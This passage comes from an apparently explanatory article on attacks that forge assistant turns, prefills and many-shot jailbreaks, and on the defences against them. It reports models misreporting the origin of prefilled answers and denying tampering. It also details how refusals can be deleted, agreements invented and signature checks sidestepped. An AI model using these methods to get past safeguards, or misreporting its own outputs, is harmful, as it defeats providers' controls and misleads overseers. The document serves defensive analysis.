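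Models may be better at spotting invented turns when they can still see the real ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) told fifteen models that they had made a choice they had not made. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. But the true choice was still visible in an earlier turn, and forged history can remove or replace that turn, leaving the model nothing to check against. Even models that reliably corrected a calm misattribution gave up the same preferences under mild social pressure.

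Harmful content could also make a forgery more obvious. When invented assistant turns described seriously harmful actions, Opus 4.5 disowned them in 88% of cases. Wang and colleagues had no genuine transcripts of the model taking such actions, so they could not tell how often it would have disowned real ones.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, give a reason for caution about that figure. They used prefills to start ten open models on answers to harmful requests, then asked each model whether its answer was intended or accidental. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed 25.3% of the answers as intended. The best performer, Qwen3-14B, claimed 12.7% of its prefilled answers and about 87% of its ordinary ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters claimed both kinds at similar rates, or claimed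 the prefilled answers more often.

When the models disowned three quarters of the answers, they were probably judging content rather than origin, so this result may not be an improvement on Opus 4.5's with trivial preferences. They mostly cited safety rules when they rejected an answer. The researchers then edited six of the models to remove a component of their hidden states that earlier work had linked to refusal, and the edited models claimed prefilled and ordinary answers as their own at nearly the same rate. Removing a random component often weakened the ability to tell the two apart as well, so that ability may not depend only on refusal.

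The models' answers also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether anyone had tampered with their response, the three larger Qwen models almost always said no, with or without a prefill. The same models could therefore disown an answer as an accident when asked one way and deny that anyone had interfered with it when asked another.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine of the models to answer the first question correctly. This training could improve the models' accuracy on that question, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made prefill attacks succeed more often on most of the models.

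## Which defences stop which form of the attack

Models rarely mention a fabricated turn unless someone asks about it, so most defences try to keep these turns from reaching the model. Whether a defence works depends on where the attacker puts the turns.

### Server-side history

With server-side history, the provider or the developer keeps the record of the conversation, and the client sends only the newest message. In the shop's case, the customer's browser would send "Yes, please" and the shop's server would add it to its own copy of the conversation, which contains no offer of a discount code. The customer cannot submit a forged list.

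In the blog post that publicised the Context Compliance Attack, Russinovich wrote that systems that store conversations on their servers, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, are "not susceptible" to it. This applies to the products rather than their models, since OpenAI's models completed most of the tasks when the researchers supplied the history. It also holds only for turns forged in the message list. A ChatGPT user can still type an invented dialogue into the message box, as Wei and colleagues did. The server stores it as a single user message, and the model reads it.

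Storing a conversation on a server doesn't establish who wrote it, either. According to OpenAI's *Create items*, a reference page for developers, a client can add up to 20 items at a time to a stored conversation, including messages with the assistant role, which are "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". OpenAI's *Items* also lists a command for deleting items, so a client could delete a genuine refusal and add an invented agreement. Developers can also still skip the storage and send the whole conversation themselves.

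Server-side history therefore protects a service against people who can reach the model only through that service. The shop's customer has no key to OpenAI's API. If the shop's server accepts only the text of a new message from the browser, and always labels it as the customer's, the customer cannot forge a turn. The shop's developer and an attacker with an API account still can.

Russinovich and Salem think storage could be a significant cost if a provider had to keep every user's conversations. Keeping them also reduces users' privacy. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, but this limit doesn't apply to items in a stored conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a design that deletes a conversation within an hour of its last use. A client that returns the next day has to resend the history, so the provider again relies on the client's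 copy.

A stricter system that stopped clients from writing or changing assistant turns would also prevent legitimate editing. Developers could no longer supply sample dialogues as assistant turns, shorten a long conversation by replacing old turns with a summary, or delete a password that the assistant had repeated.

### Signed history

With signed history, the client keeps the conversation record, but the provider can detect changes to it. Russinovich and Salem consider this more scalable than storing every conversation. The provider only needs to keep a secret key.

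They don't specify a scheme, but a standard choice would be a message authentication code (MAC), a function that turns a key and a text of any length into a short tag:

tag = MAC(key, system prompt + turn 1 + turn 2 + … + turn n)

Suppose a customer asks when the shop opens and the assistant answers "At nine." The server uses a secret key to compute a tag, say 7c1e, over the system prompt and both turns, and sends it with the reply. (A real tag would be much longer to prevent guessing.) With the next question, the client returns the two turns and the tag, and the server repeats the calculation. If nothing has changed, it gets 7c1e again and continues. If the customer has replaced "At nine." with an offer of the discount code, the server gets a different result, say b208, and refuses the request. The customer can't produce the right tag for the altered text without the key.

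The tag has to cover the whole conversation. If each reply had a separate tag, the customer could delete a refusal, or move a genuine "Yes, of course" from another conversation to just after a request for the code, and every tag would still be valid.

The server must also refuse any list that contains an assistant turn but no tag. Otherwise an attacker could leave the tag out, and the server would treat the forged list as an ordinary unsigned one. This rule would stop prefills too, since a prefill is an assistant turn that the provider never signed. A conversation's opening message needs no tag, because no history comes before it.

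A valid tag proves only that the text is unchanged. A Crescendo conversation would pass because the model wrote every reply. A conversation in which one of the customer's messages contains a mockup would also pass, because the provider would sign that message along with the rest.

### Anthropic's check on thinking blocks

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a check that works much like signed history but covers less. Recent Claude models reason before they answer, and the API returns this reasoning to the client as an encrypted "thinking block". The client sends the block back with later requests so that the model can build on it.

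In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer describes tests of such blocks from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies' servers rejected blocks that the client had altered. But they accepted unaltered blocks in a different conversation, and even from a different account, because the encryption didn't tie a block to its original context. According to an update of 11 August 2026, a group of European researchers then developed the idea into a working attack.

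Anthropic's API now checks that a block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, according to the help article *Preserved thinking*. If they don't match, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the block removed instead, so the model answers without seeing it.

Anthropic's stated reason is illicit distillation, which means using a model's output, especially its reasoning, to train another model without permission. Anthropic says a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. It does not mention forged agreements.

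Whether the check applies depends on the model and the age of the account. It applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation abuse there. Older accounts can opt in, as Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states for that model.

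The check doesn't apply to a request without thinking blocks. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* tells developers who get the error that they can remove every thinking block from the history, leave the rest of each turn in place and try again. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* confirms that assistant turns don't need a thinking block and that a history "assembled from mixed sources" passes validation without them. Anthropic's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, says a conversation may even include a turn from another company's model as plain text. The troubleshooting advice predates Fable 5.2, but the release notes for that model also describe an error only when a request sends back a thinking block after an edit.

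The check therefore protects only the model's reasoning. An attacker who writes a history from scratch has no thinking blocks to send, so a forged offer of the discount code would pass. A rule for older Claude models came slightly closer to preventing this. In their manual thinking mode, the last assistant turn had to begin with a thinking block, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* notes that the newer adaptive mode drops this requirement.

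Anthropic warns that its change may disrupt products that summarise old turns, insert reminders or change the available tools during a conversation. It has built replacements for some of these edits, including a feature that summarises old turns on the server. A full check, with a signature over every turn, would create the same problems for products that never send thinking blocks back.

### Refusing prefills and filtering reserved tokens

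Some interfaces reject prefills, as Anthropic's API has done since Claude 4.6. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* presents this as a result of better models no longer needing prefills for most purposes, not as a safety measure. The change still prevents prefill attacks on these models, but it doesn't prevent attacks that use forged history, because developers can still add assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation.

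One of the substitutes for prefilling that Anthropic recommends resembles a mockup. If a response breaks off, the developer can quote its last words in a user message and ask the model to continue. The model cannot reliably tell a real quotation from an invented one. But unlike a prefill, the quoted text is part of the user's message, and the model still has to begin its own answer.

Reserved-token filters such as OpenAI's address a different form of the attack, in which a customer types the chat template's own markers to end the user turn early and open a false assistant turn within the same message.

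A filter of this kind stops only exact copies of the markers. Wei and colleagues found that other role labels can have the same effect. The filter also doesn't stop forged history, because the template adds the genuine markers.

### Detectors and output filters

Microsoft's Prompt Shields scans user messages, documents and tool output. Developers can set it to block suspected attacks or only annotate them.

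Microsoft's documentation gives no detection rate for mockups or any other class of attack. It also gives no false-positive rate, although it advises developers who get false positives to consider annotating instead of blocking. The filter's result shows only whether it detected and blocked an attack, not the attack's class, so a developer would have to test the filter on known mockups to find out how many it catches.

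Microsoft's definition of a mockup covers only turns inside a single user query, so it excludes forged history. In the Context Compliance Attack, the newest user message may be just "Yes, please," and a detector that read only this message would find nothing suspicious.

For documents, Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, a preview feature that is off by default. It converts a document's text to base-64, an encoding of mostly letters and digits, to signal to the model that it should trust the text less. This could help against a mockup in a product review, since the text would no longer look like a conversation. But Microsoft gives no success rate for Spotlighting either, and the encoding makes documents longer and more expensive to process.

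An output filter checks the model's answer instead. Russinovich recommends input and output filters as an extra layer of protection, even for models that accept history from the client. An output filter can work wherever the attacker put the invented turns, but it has to recognise the restricted content. A general filter might identify instructions for making a weapon, but a discount code looks harmless, so the shop would need its own filter to search each reply for the code. Attackers can evade both input and output filters.

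### Training against many-shot attacks

Early attempts to train models against many-shot jailbreaking had limited success. According to Ackerman and Panickssery's summary of work by Anil and colleagues, fine-tuning and removing role tags raised the starting level of the power law but did not change its slope, so a long enough prompt would still work.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result on Llama-3.1-8B by combining the two measures. They assumed that the model's host would strip the real role tags from user input, which they call input sanitization, and that attackers would then invent substitutes. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate reply. Half of these attacks used real tags and half used random substitutes. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences, included to preserve the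 model's normal abilities.

They then tested the model with four sets of 100 attacks. Three sets sought answers to harmful questions, and the fourth tried to make the model insult the user. The fine-tuning data included other examples from the first and fourth sets, but none from the second or third. The table shows the share of replies that two AI judges considered appropriate, averaged across the judges. Each prompt contained as many invented exchanges as would reliably fit, which was 28 for the third set and 48 for the others.

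| Attack | Original model, real tags | Original model, substitute tags | Fine-tuned model, real tags | Fine-tuned model, substitute tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Removing the real tags stopped almost all attacks with harmful questions, even without fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this was partly because such a small model couldn't interpret the unfamiliar tags, so the measure might help larger models less. The substitute tags were also random, unlike those Wei and colleagues tailored to each model. Fine-tuning is the more convincing defence here, because it worked with both kinds of tag and on all four sets.

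In three of the sets, adding examples no longer made the fine-tuned model more likely to give the harmful reply. In the first set it still did, though the likelihood rose more slowly than before. The researchers estimate that attacks of this kind would begin to succeed at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the model's context window. They think their training slowed or stopped the increase because it included attacks with substitute tags. A model fine-tuned without those attacks did not generalise beyond its training data.

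The fine-tuned model kept most of its other abilities. It refused fewer harmless requests than before and did about as well on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt. But in side-by-side comparisons of ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried adding signals to the model's hidden states that marked text as the user's or the model's own. This might have addressed what Ye and colleagues later called role confusion. But the signals either had no effect on the attacks or also disrupted normal processing, and fine-tuning with them was not reliably better than fine-tuning alone.

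It is unclear how well these results apply to current models. The tests used a context window of 8,192 tokens, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a window of a million, about 120 times as large. The training data also included only attacks with at least eight invented exchanges, so the study provides little evidence about attacks that use a single forged agreement.

### Open-weight models

Training is especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. No provider can then keep the history, check a signature or refuse a prefill, and users can remove any filter that comes with the software.

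Russinovich and Salem suggest that developers could modify the model itself to reject a history with an invalid signature. This would be hard to enforce because the software would also have to sign the model's new replies, which would put the signing key on the attacker's own computer.

Ackerman and Panickssery recommend fine-tuning for open-weight models because it remains part of the model wherever the model runs. They acknowledge, though, that users can undo any safety fine-tuning on an open-weight model. A company that offers an open-weight model through its own service can still use the other defences there.

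The table below shows which placements each defence covers, assuming that server-side history accepts only new user messages from the client, and that signed history covers every turn and is rejected if a tag is missing.

| Defence | Mockup in a user message | Mockup in a document | Forged history | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side history | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signed history | No | No | Yes | Yes |
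| Anthropic's check on thinking blocks | No | No | Only if the request includes thinking blocks | No |
| Refusal of prefills | No | No | No | Yes |
| Filter for reserved tokens | Exact markers only | Exact markers only, if it scans documents | No | No |
| Prompt Shields | Intended to, but no published rate | Intended to, but no published rate | Outside the mockup definition | Outside the mockup definition |
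| Output filter | If it recognises the content | If it recognises the content | If it recognises the content | If it recognises the content |
| Fine-tuning against many-shot attacks | Long series of examples, on one small model | Not tested | Long series of examples, on one small model | Not tested |
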